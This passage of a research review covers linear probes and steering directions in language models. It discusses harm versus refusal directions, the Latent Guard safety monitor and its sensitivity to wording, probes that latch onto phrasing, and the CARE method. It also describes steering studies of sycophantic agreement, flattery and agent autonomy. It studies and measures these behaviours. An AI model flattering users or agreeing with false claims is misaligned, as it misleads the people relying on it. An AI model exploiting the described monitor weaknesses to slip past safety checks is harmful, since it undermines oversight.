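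A steering test by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A judgement that the request is harmful favours "Certainly", while a general push towards refusal favours "No". For harmless requests, such as one about making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". Zhao and colleagues accepted, in reply to a reader of their online summary, that the refusal direction may simply promote words of refusal rather than a decision to decline.

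The harm and refusal signals are separate but connected. When Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs in OLMo-3, refusal responded to little more than a single harm direction, while the model's moral judgements drew on broader moral content. This may not hold for other models, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to depend on the broader content too. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples harm and refusal to make models safer. If it works as intended, it should also leave fewer exceptions that researchers can use to tell the two apart.

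Zhao and colleagues turned the harm reading into a safeguard called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. They report that it was 75 per cent accurate on persuasively worded harmful requests to Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. The harm reading also changed little after fine-tuning that altered which requests a model refused. However, Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that Latent Guard's reading shifts with a request's wording even when the intent stays the same.

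### Probes that learn the phrasing

A probe for harmful requests can depend heavily on their wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions, using Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on new requests from the same collections but fell sharply on other collections. One probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, but flagged 10 per cent of the harmless requests in another collection. A badly placed threshold cannot be the only problem, because the probe scored those harmless requests higher than every harmful request in HarmBench.

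To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the grammar, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classed between 63 and 92 per cent of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless requests to remove phrasing typical of harmful ones, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes also misclassified 40 to 80 per cent of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

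Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned superficial patterns. This is weaker evidence about the activations than about the probes, because every harmful training example came from one collection and every harmless one from another, so harm and the style of the collection always varied together. Separating them requires training data with harmful and harmless requests written in the same style.

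### One shared direction and a correction for each style

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) uses data of that kind. Its method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), requires one label for the concept and another for the context, which the paper calls the environment. For harm, the environment is the style of the prompt. Some requests are direct, and others, called adversarial, use role-play, a hypothetical or obscure wording. The paper calls this task refusal, but the labels record whether a request is harmful, regardless of how the model responds.

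CARE fits one vector w₀ for all environments and one vector w_z for each environment z. It keeps only the part of w_z that is perpendicular to w₀, called the residual, and scales both parts to length 1. Writing u₀ for the scaled shared direction and u_z for the scaled residual, the score for an activation h is

score = u₀ᵀh + u_zᵀh + b.

A probe can use this full score if it knows the environment. Otherwise it can use the shared direction alone, with its own constant.

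Training minimises a weighted sum of up to three terms:

1. The joint loss is the classification error of the full score (a cross-entropy, as in logistic regression), averaged over environments.
2. The environment signal loss is the same error for the residual alone, which stops the residual from becoming uninformative.
3. An optional invariance penalty applies to the shared direction alone. One version is the variance of its loss across environments, and another is the gap between its worst loss and its average loss.

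The joint loss accounts for most of the shared direction's accuracy. Over ten combinations of task, model and layer, the direction's average accuracy on validation data was 79.4 per cent with the joint loss alone, 83.5 per cent with the first two terms, and 52.2 per cent with the second alone. For harm in Gemma-2B, the joint loss alone performed best on validation data, so CARE's best-known result uses neither of the other terms.

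### Removing and reversing the link between style and harm

In the training data, 95 per cent of harmful requests were adversarial and 95 per cent of harmless ones were direct. With 500 training prompts, only about 25 were exceptions. Karlekar and colleagues tested each probe on data with the same correlation between harmfulness and style, with no correlation, and with the correlation reversed, so that 95 per cent of harmful requests were direct.

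The table gives accuracy in per cent for layer 10 of Gemma-2B. The first row is what a probe would score if it detected only style. The last column can be calculated from the scores with the same and reversed links, because each score is a weighted average of accuracy on requests that follow the training pattern and accuracy on requests that break it.

| Method | Same link | No link | Reversed link | Requests that break the pattern |
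|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style alone | 95 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference in means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 41 |
| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 | 44 |
| Orthogonalised after training, shared part | 94.3 | 71.0 | 47.0 | 44 |
| Orthogonalised after training, with residual | 95.0 | 59.2 | 23.6 | 20 |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 81 |
| CARE, with residual | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 | 40 |

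CARE's shared direction is the worst probe in the first column but by far the best in the next two. A researcher who tested only on data like the training data would have rejected it.

Orthogonalising after training means fitting an ordinary logistic regression to all the data, then adding a perpendicular residual for each style. This fails because the regression's weight vector already includes the style, and adding a perpendicular residual does not remove it. The residual makes the probe even worse, probably because it is chosen by style and 19 out of 20 adversarial requests in training were harmful, so it can push every adversarial request towards "harmful". CARE's own residual seems to do the same. On another task, telling singular from plural subjects in Ministral 3B, the full CARE score reached 93.3, 50.0 and 6.1 per cent in the three tests, almost exactly what detecting the environment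 alone would give. The shared direction alone reached 99.0, 89.7 and 79.4 per cent.

Three other methods used the style labels to fit a single direction with an invariance penalty or a reweighted loss. For harm in Gemma-2B, they scored 47.0 to 47.5 per cent under the reversed link, little better than logistic regression. The design of the data may explain why. These methods compare a probe's loss on direct requests with its loss on adversarial ones, but a probe that detects only style is right 95 per cent of the time on both. This comparison therefore does not reveal that the probe relies on style, whereas comparing the four combinations of style and harm would.

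The results for Qwen2.5-7B are much weaker. Under the reversed link, CARE's shared direction scored 44.5 per cent at layer 10 and 51.5 per cent at layer 15, compared with 33.6 and 37.2 per cent for logistic regression. By the same calculation as in the table, CARE's direction classified only about 42 and 49 per cent of the requests that broke the training pattern correctly. CARE reduced this model's dependence on style, but most of it remained.

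Karlekar and colleagues also applied the probes to 400 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset they had not used for training. Half the prompts were harmful, and the two styles were equally represented. For Gemma-2B, the shared direction scored 79.7 per cent and the next best method scored 66.5. Sampling error with 400 prompts is about 2 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage was only about 3 points at either layer.

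In a third task, the statements were toxic or harmless, and each environment consisted of statements about one social group. Statements about LGBTQ people made up 65 per cent of the training data, and statements about seven other groups made up 5 per cent each. On an even mixture of the groups, the shared direction had an accuracy of 83.1 per cent in Ministral 3B, compared with 77.3 per cent for the best alternative. It also had the highest average accuracy on five groups absent from training, in all three combinations of model and layer.

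### When the context changes the concept's own direction

CARE keeps the residuals, even though they hurt accuracy in Gemma-2B, because a model may really encode a concept differently in different contexts. Suppose harm moves the activations of direct requests by (3, 4) and those of adversarial requests by (3, −4). The shared part is then (3, 0), and the residuals are (0, 4) and (0, −4). Bürger and colleagues' model of truth has the same structure, with negation in place of style.

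The shared direction alone misclassifies 23 per cent of requests when each coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation 2 and the threshold is well placed. Adding the correct residual with equal weight, as CARE does, lowers the error to 11 per cent. Adding the other style's residual instead raises it to 57 per cent.

The correction that chemists use for warm apples would remove part of the harm signal here. It would project out the differences between direct and adversarial versions of the same request, and in this example those differences lie partly along the second coordinate, with opposite signs for harmful and harmless requests. Projecting out that coordinate would shorten the harm signal from 5 to 3, even for a monitor that was given the style. Temperature is safer to remove to the extent that it changes the spectra of sweet and sour apples in the same way.

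Karlekar and colleagues proved that CARE can recover both parts exactly in idealised cases like this one, given unlimited data and suitable weights on the first two losses. With only two environments, their conditions require the residuals to be exact opposites. The proof also relies on both losses, so it does not cover the Gemma-2B result.

They then planted concepts with a known structure in real GPT-2 activations, trained with a strong link between environment and label, and tested with that link reversed. They also measured how much accuracy fell when each example received the other environment's residual, which they call the swap cost. The CARE column shows results for the version that penalises the variance of the loss, and both methods with residuals use the correct residual for each example.

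| What determines the label | Logistic regression (%) | Orthogonalised after training (%) | CARE (%) | Swap cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared direction | 99.7 | 91.8 | 99.7 | Near zero |
| A shared direction and perpendicular residuals | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | Modest |
| A shared direction and residuals that partly oppose it | 95.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | Large |
| Conflicting directions with nothing useful in common | 54.1 | 92.8 | 96.4 | Large |

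The swap cost follows the planted structure, so it looks like a useful diagnostic, but Karlekar and colleagues report it only for these constructed data. The evidence from real concepts is mixed. At layer 9 of GPT-2, adding the residuals raised the accuracy for toxicity on an even mixture of groups from 61.5 to 68.0 per cent, as expected if the model encodes toxicity differently for different groups. In Ministral 3B, it lowered the accuracy from 83.1 to 73.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, which suggests that the category of harm may be a better environment than the style of the prompt.

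A monitor can use a residual only if it is given the prompt's style, just as a separate calibration for each breed of cow can be used only when the breed is known. WildGuard supplies the style of every prompt, but in practice a second classifier would have to identify it. Whenever that classifier was wrong, the probe would perform worse, as it does when styles are swapped.

### How much the environment labels contribute

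The comparison with logistic regression came out differently on GPT-2's real activations than in the first row of the last table. In that row, the environment is purely a confounder, and logistic regression handles the reversed link as well as CARE does, as the algebra of filters predicts. But when the researchers used real activations at the same layer to tell singular from plural subjects, logistic regression fell from 93.2 to 19.2 per cent, while CARE's shared direction fell only from 99.4 to 84.5.

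CARE's environment labels do not seem to explain the difference. Karlekar and colleagues retrained CARE on this task after randomly flipping a share of the labels. When half were flipped, the labels carried no information about the environment, but the shared direction still scored 88.0 per cent under the reversed link in GPT-2, compared with 83.5 with correct labels in the same experiment. In Ministral 3B, it scored 75.0, compared with 77.6. They take this as a sign that the shared direction is stable. It also means that something other than knowledge of the environments must produce most of the gain on this task. They did not repeat the experiment for harm.

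The ordinary regressions may have stopped training too early. Every method stopped according to its accuracy on validation data, where the environment alone predicts 95 per cent of the labels, so a probe that had learned only the environment would already have little room to improve. The constructed data were also centred and rescaled, which makes a regression easier to fit. A researcher could test this explanation by rescaling the real activations in the same way and choosing the stopping point on validation data with equal numbers of all four combinations of style and harm.

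## Sycophantic agreement, honest agreement and praise: testing separation by intervention

Karlekar and colleagues judged their probes by how accurately the probes detected harm. A probe can do well on that test even if the direction it finds is one the model doesn't use, or one that also affects other behaviours. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) gives an example from Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, working as an agent with tools. Two probes at the same layer, one for eagerness to use tools and one for willingness to take risks, explained 79.2 and 79.5 per cent of the variance in their labels. Their directions were nearly perpendicular. Adding the first direction to the activations made the model call more tools, while adding the second mostly made it do less.

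Steering can show whether the model uses a direction and what else the direction changes, provided the researcher measures all the related behaviours, including those that should stay the same.

### Cross-sensitivities

Makers of gas detectors publish results of this kind. Industrial Scientific's *electrochemical sensor cross interference table* (2019) has a row for each gas and a column for each sensor, and each cell gives the sensor's percentage response to that gas. Ideally, each sensor would respond only to its own gas, but ethylene produces responses of 77 and 55 per cent in two of the sensors.

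For a language model, the rows are the directions added and the columns are the behaviours measured. The numbers below are illustrative and give the change in each behaviour's rate, in percentage points, per unit of steering.

| Direction added | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +20 | +5 | 0 |
| Genuine agreement | +10 | +20 | 0 |
| Praise | 0 | 0 | +15 |

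In this table, steering either kind of agreement also changes the other, while praise is separate. To raise sycophantic agreement alone, a researcher could add one unit of the first direction and subtract a quarter of a unit of the second. Genuine agreement then changes by 5 − 5 = 0, and sycophantic agreement rises by 20 − 2.5 = 17.5. Chemists similarly solve linear equations to correct for overlap between sensors in an array. The correction works only if the effects add and grow in proportion to the steering strength.

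### Three behaviours and the angles between them

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ran this test on real models in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. In their data, a user states a claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks the model for the answer. Repeating a false claim counts as sycophantic agreement, and repeating a true one counts as genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, whether or not the model agrees.

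The experiments used only questions the model could answer when the user made no claim. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and appear in at least 80 per cent of 50 sampled replies. The nine datasets covered arithmetic and simple facts, and combined true and false claims with replies that did or did not contain praise. Some replies contained remarks that only resembled praise, such as "You are not exceptional", so that a direction could not succeed by detecting certain words.

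Each direction was the difference between the mean last-token activations of replies with the behaviour and of all other replies. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, these directions distinguished the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The cosine between the two agreement directions fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The cosine between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

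The right angle at layer 25 is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Let t be the average effect of agreeing on the activations, and u half the difference between agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one. If agreement and disagreement are equally common for true and false claims, the two directions are proportional to t + u for genuine agreement and t − u for sycophantic agreement. These are a sum and a difference of the same two patterns, as in Bürger and colleagues' model of negated statements. When t and u are perpendicular,

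cosine = (‖t‖² − ‖u‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖u‖²).

The vector u is 7 per cent as long as t when the cosine is 0.99, and 93 per cent as long when the cosine is 0.07. The model could therefore have one agreement pattern at every layer and gradually add a signal for whether the claim is true. These percentages are approximate because the published cosines compare the main direction across all nine datasets.

### Steering each behaviour

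Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the activations, one layer at a time. This table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the intended behaviour and for whichever of the other two changed more.

| Direction | Qwen3-30B: intended | Qwen3-30B: other | Qwen3-4B: intended | Qwen3-4B: other | Llama 3.1 8B: intended | Llama 3.1 8B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
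| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering changes the intended behaviour much more than the others. But because of the knowledge filter, the models almost never agreed with false claims before steering and almost always agreed with true ones. Sycophantic agreement had little room to fall and genuine agreement had little room to rise, so the researchers steered towards the first and away from the second.

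One shared agreement direction could produce the same result. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing are −5 for false claims and +5 for true ones, and steering shifts both by the same amount.

| Shift in log-odds | Agrees with false claims (%) | Agrees with true claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| +4 | 26.9 | 100.0 |
| −4 | 0.0 | 73.1 |

Each push appears to change only one behaviour, even though both pushes use the same direction.

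In a harder test that left more room for change, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 questions that invite common misconceptions. They did not apply the knowledge filter. Before steering, 49.8 per cent of replies agreed with a false claim and 6.2 per cent agreed with a true one. The table gives changes in percentage points at steering strengths of −32 and +32.

| Direction | Sycophantic agreement, −32 | Sycophantic agreement, +32 | Genuine agreement, −32 | Genuine agreement, +32 |
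|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | +2.9 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | −0.2 | +0.9 | −0.9 | +2.9 |
| Praise | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These small changes are better evidence of separation than the large ones above. A single shift in the log-odds of agreeing that raised genuine agreement from 6.2 to 9.1 per cent should also have raised sycophantic agreement by about ten points, but the actual rise was 0.9 points. So the model treats agreement with true claims differently from agreement with false ones. It could still do this with one agreement signal and one truth signal. Steering along t and u separately, on questions where both rates can rise and fall, would help distinguish the two explanations.

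In longer conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief, the separation was less consistent. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for steering towards genuine agreement. But both increased the average number of times the model changed its position by about as much, 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

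The researchers measured praise by having the model complete the words "you are" and having a classifier judge the adjective. This test shows whether steering changes the model's choice of adjective, but not how often the model flatters people unprompted.

### Separation can depend on the model

Sycophantic agreement may itself have parts. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated giving in on facts from giving in on opinions. In their conversations, the model first corrects or disagrees with the user, who then pushes back with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." The table shows how far, in percentage points, each direction could move each sycophancy rate.

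| Direction | Gemma 3 12B: facts | Gemma 3 12B: opinions | Llama 3.1 8B: facts | Llama 3.1 8B: opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 68 | 82 | 22 | 19 |
| Opinions | 64 | 80 | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the facts and opinion directions have a cosine of 0.84 and are practically interchangeable. In Llama, their cosine is −0.11, and Baez and colleagues conclude that the representations are more distinct. However, only the opinion direction is selective in Llama, because the facts direction affects both kinds of sycophancy about equally. Even so, using the two directions with separate strengths reduced Llama's sycophancy to 9 per cent on facts and 7 per cent on opinions, compared with 11 and 14 per cent for a single combined direction.

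Wording may explain part of the Gemma result. A classifier given only the words of the reply detected factual sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the activation probe. Both of Gemma's directions could therefore partly represent a general apologetic style.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

A table of three behaviours can miss side effects on other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, using another language model to score the replies. About 50 of the behaviours in each model had a direction that reliably changed that behaviour. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the possible side effects were statistically significant. A typical significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 points for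 random directions.

One pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the table. Directions that made replies more elaborate raised initiative, explanation and examples together, and directions that made replies terse lowered all three.

The cosine between two directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Because cosine is symmetric, it can't capture cases where steering towards one concept affects a second differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

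The distinction between patterns and filters explains how this can happen. Let vᵢ be the direction added, and let wⱼ be the weights the rest of the model uses to turn activations into behaviour j. For small pushes, the side effect of i on j is wⱼᵀvᵢ. Suppose the directions are perpendicular, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and the weights are w₁ = (1, −0.5) and w₂ = (0.5, 1). Steering along v₁ then raises behaviour 2 by 0.5, and steering along v₂ lowers behaviour 1 by 0.5.

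Ong and colleagues used a similar product to predict side effects without steering. They used ordinary text to fit a linear map from the steered layer to a later one, passed each direction through the map, and applied probes for the other behaviours to the result. For the tenth of side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign.

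Yap's five directions also had broad side effects. The table gives the change in each behaviour divided by its standard deviation, at a steering strength of 2.

| Direction | Deference | Risk-taking | Persistence | Tool use | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Risk-taking | −1.29 | 0.40 | −0.49 | 0.26 | 1.29 |
| Persistence | −1.29 | 0.47 | −0.52 | 0.25 | 1.29 |
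| Tool use | −0.68 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Autonomy | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Yap concludes that all five directions mainly affect a single tendency to act without asking. The measurements exaggerate this because an agent counts as autonomous if it never asked the user anything and as deferential if it did. Those two columns must therefore mirror each other. An agent that stops using tools also counts as autonomous, which may explain the two values of 1.29, since Yap found that these directions mostly suppressed activity.

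Studies of persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, also report side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.60, and steering with the "nervous" vector also changed carelessness, though less than it changed nervousness. *Persona Matters* (2026) found that such vectors shifted the quality score of short answers by an average of 0.172 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that pairs of steerable traits could interfere destructively when their vectors were combined.

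### A table holds only for its conditions

Industrial Scientific states that its cross-sensitivity percentages apply only to new sensors. One sensor does not respond to ethanol when new but shows a 50 per cent response once it is old or its filter is saturated. Cross-effect tables for language models similarly depend on the layer, the prompts and especially the strength of the intervention.

The effect of a direction can vary irregularly with its strength, as Yap's tool-use direction shows. At a strength of 2, the share of tasks in which the model called no tools rose from 38 to 58 per cent. At 3, the share fell to 26 per cent, and the model searched the web compulsively. The autonomy direction worked at 2 and 3, but at 5 the model made no tool calls.

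The usable range of steering strengths also differs between models. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered models towards explaining things by analogy. Overall quality peaked at a strength of 1.0 in Gemma 2 and collapsed at 1.5 and above, whereas in Qwen2.5 it was still rising at 2.0. High strengths caused problems partly because the steering direction overlapped with the one for the word "Imagine". Projecting out that word's direction stopped one kind of collapse, but Gemma 2 still got worse above 1.0.

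Large pushes can take activations outside the range that the later layers normally receive. Adding α times a direction v to an average activation moves it a squared distance of

α²·vᵀΣ⁻¹v

from the centre, where Σ is the covariance of ordinary activations. Apart from a factor for sample size, this is the leverage that chemists use to detect unusual samples. Suppose that the means with and without a behaviour are 2 units apart, and that activations normally vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. Adding the difference in means once moves an activation by 2 standard deviations, and adding it four times moves it by 8. Few or no ordinary texts would produce such an activation, so a linear relationship measured near the centre may no longer apply.

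Language models also rescale activations before each block of a layer. If an added vector is perpendicular to the activation and three times as long, rescaling the sum to the original length leaves the original content at 1/√10, or 32 per cent, of its former strength. With a much longer added vector, every prompt ends up with nearly the same activation. But size is not the whole explanation, because quality did not change when Xu added random vectors as long as the analogy vector in Gemma 2 9B.

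Ong and colleagues limited this problem by choosing, for each direction, a range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent. They fitted a straight line to the results at five strengths within that range. Tests rejected the straight line for 12 to 23 per cent of prompts, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance, but the curvature was usually small. A table based on slopes over a checked range is more informative than one based on a single strength, though it doesn't show the effects of stronger interventions.

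### Averages can hide opposite effects

Even a suitable steering strength may not work on every prompt. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 behaviours and checked whether the intended answer became more likely relative to the alternative. It became less likely on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

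Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond reliably to steering along the difference in means: how closely the difference within each pair of training examples matched the average difference, and how well the two classes separated along the steering direction. For behaviours that responded poorly, the classes overlapped along that direction, but other linear classifiers could still separate them.

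Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 but performed about equally well on average, so better prompts alone may not make steering reliable.

Side effects could vary between prompts in the same way. If steering raises praise by 5 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 5 on the other half, the average is zero and the table shows no side effect. Ong and colleagues' significance test would also miss this, because it checks whether the average slope differs from zero. Reporting how many prompts showed an increase and how many showed a decrease would reveal it.
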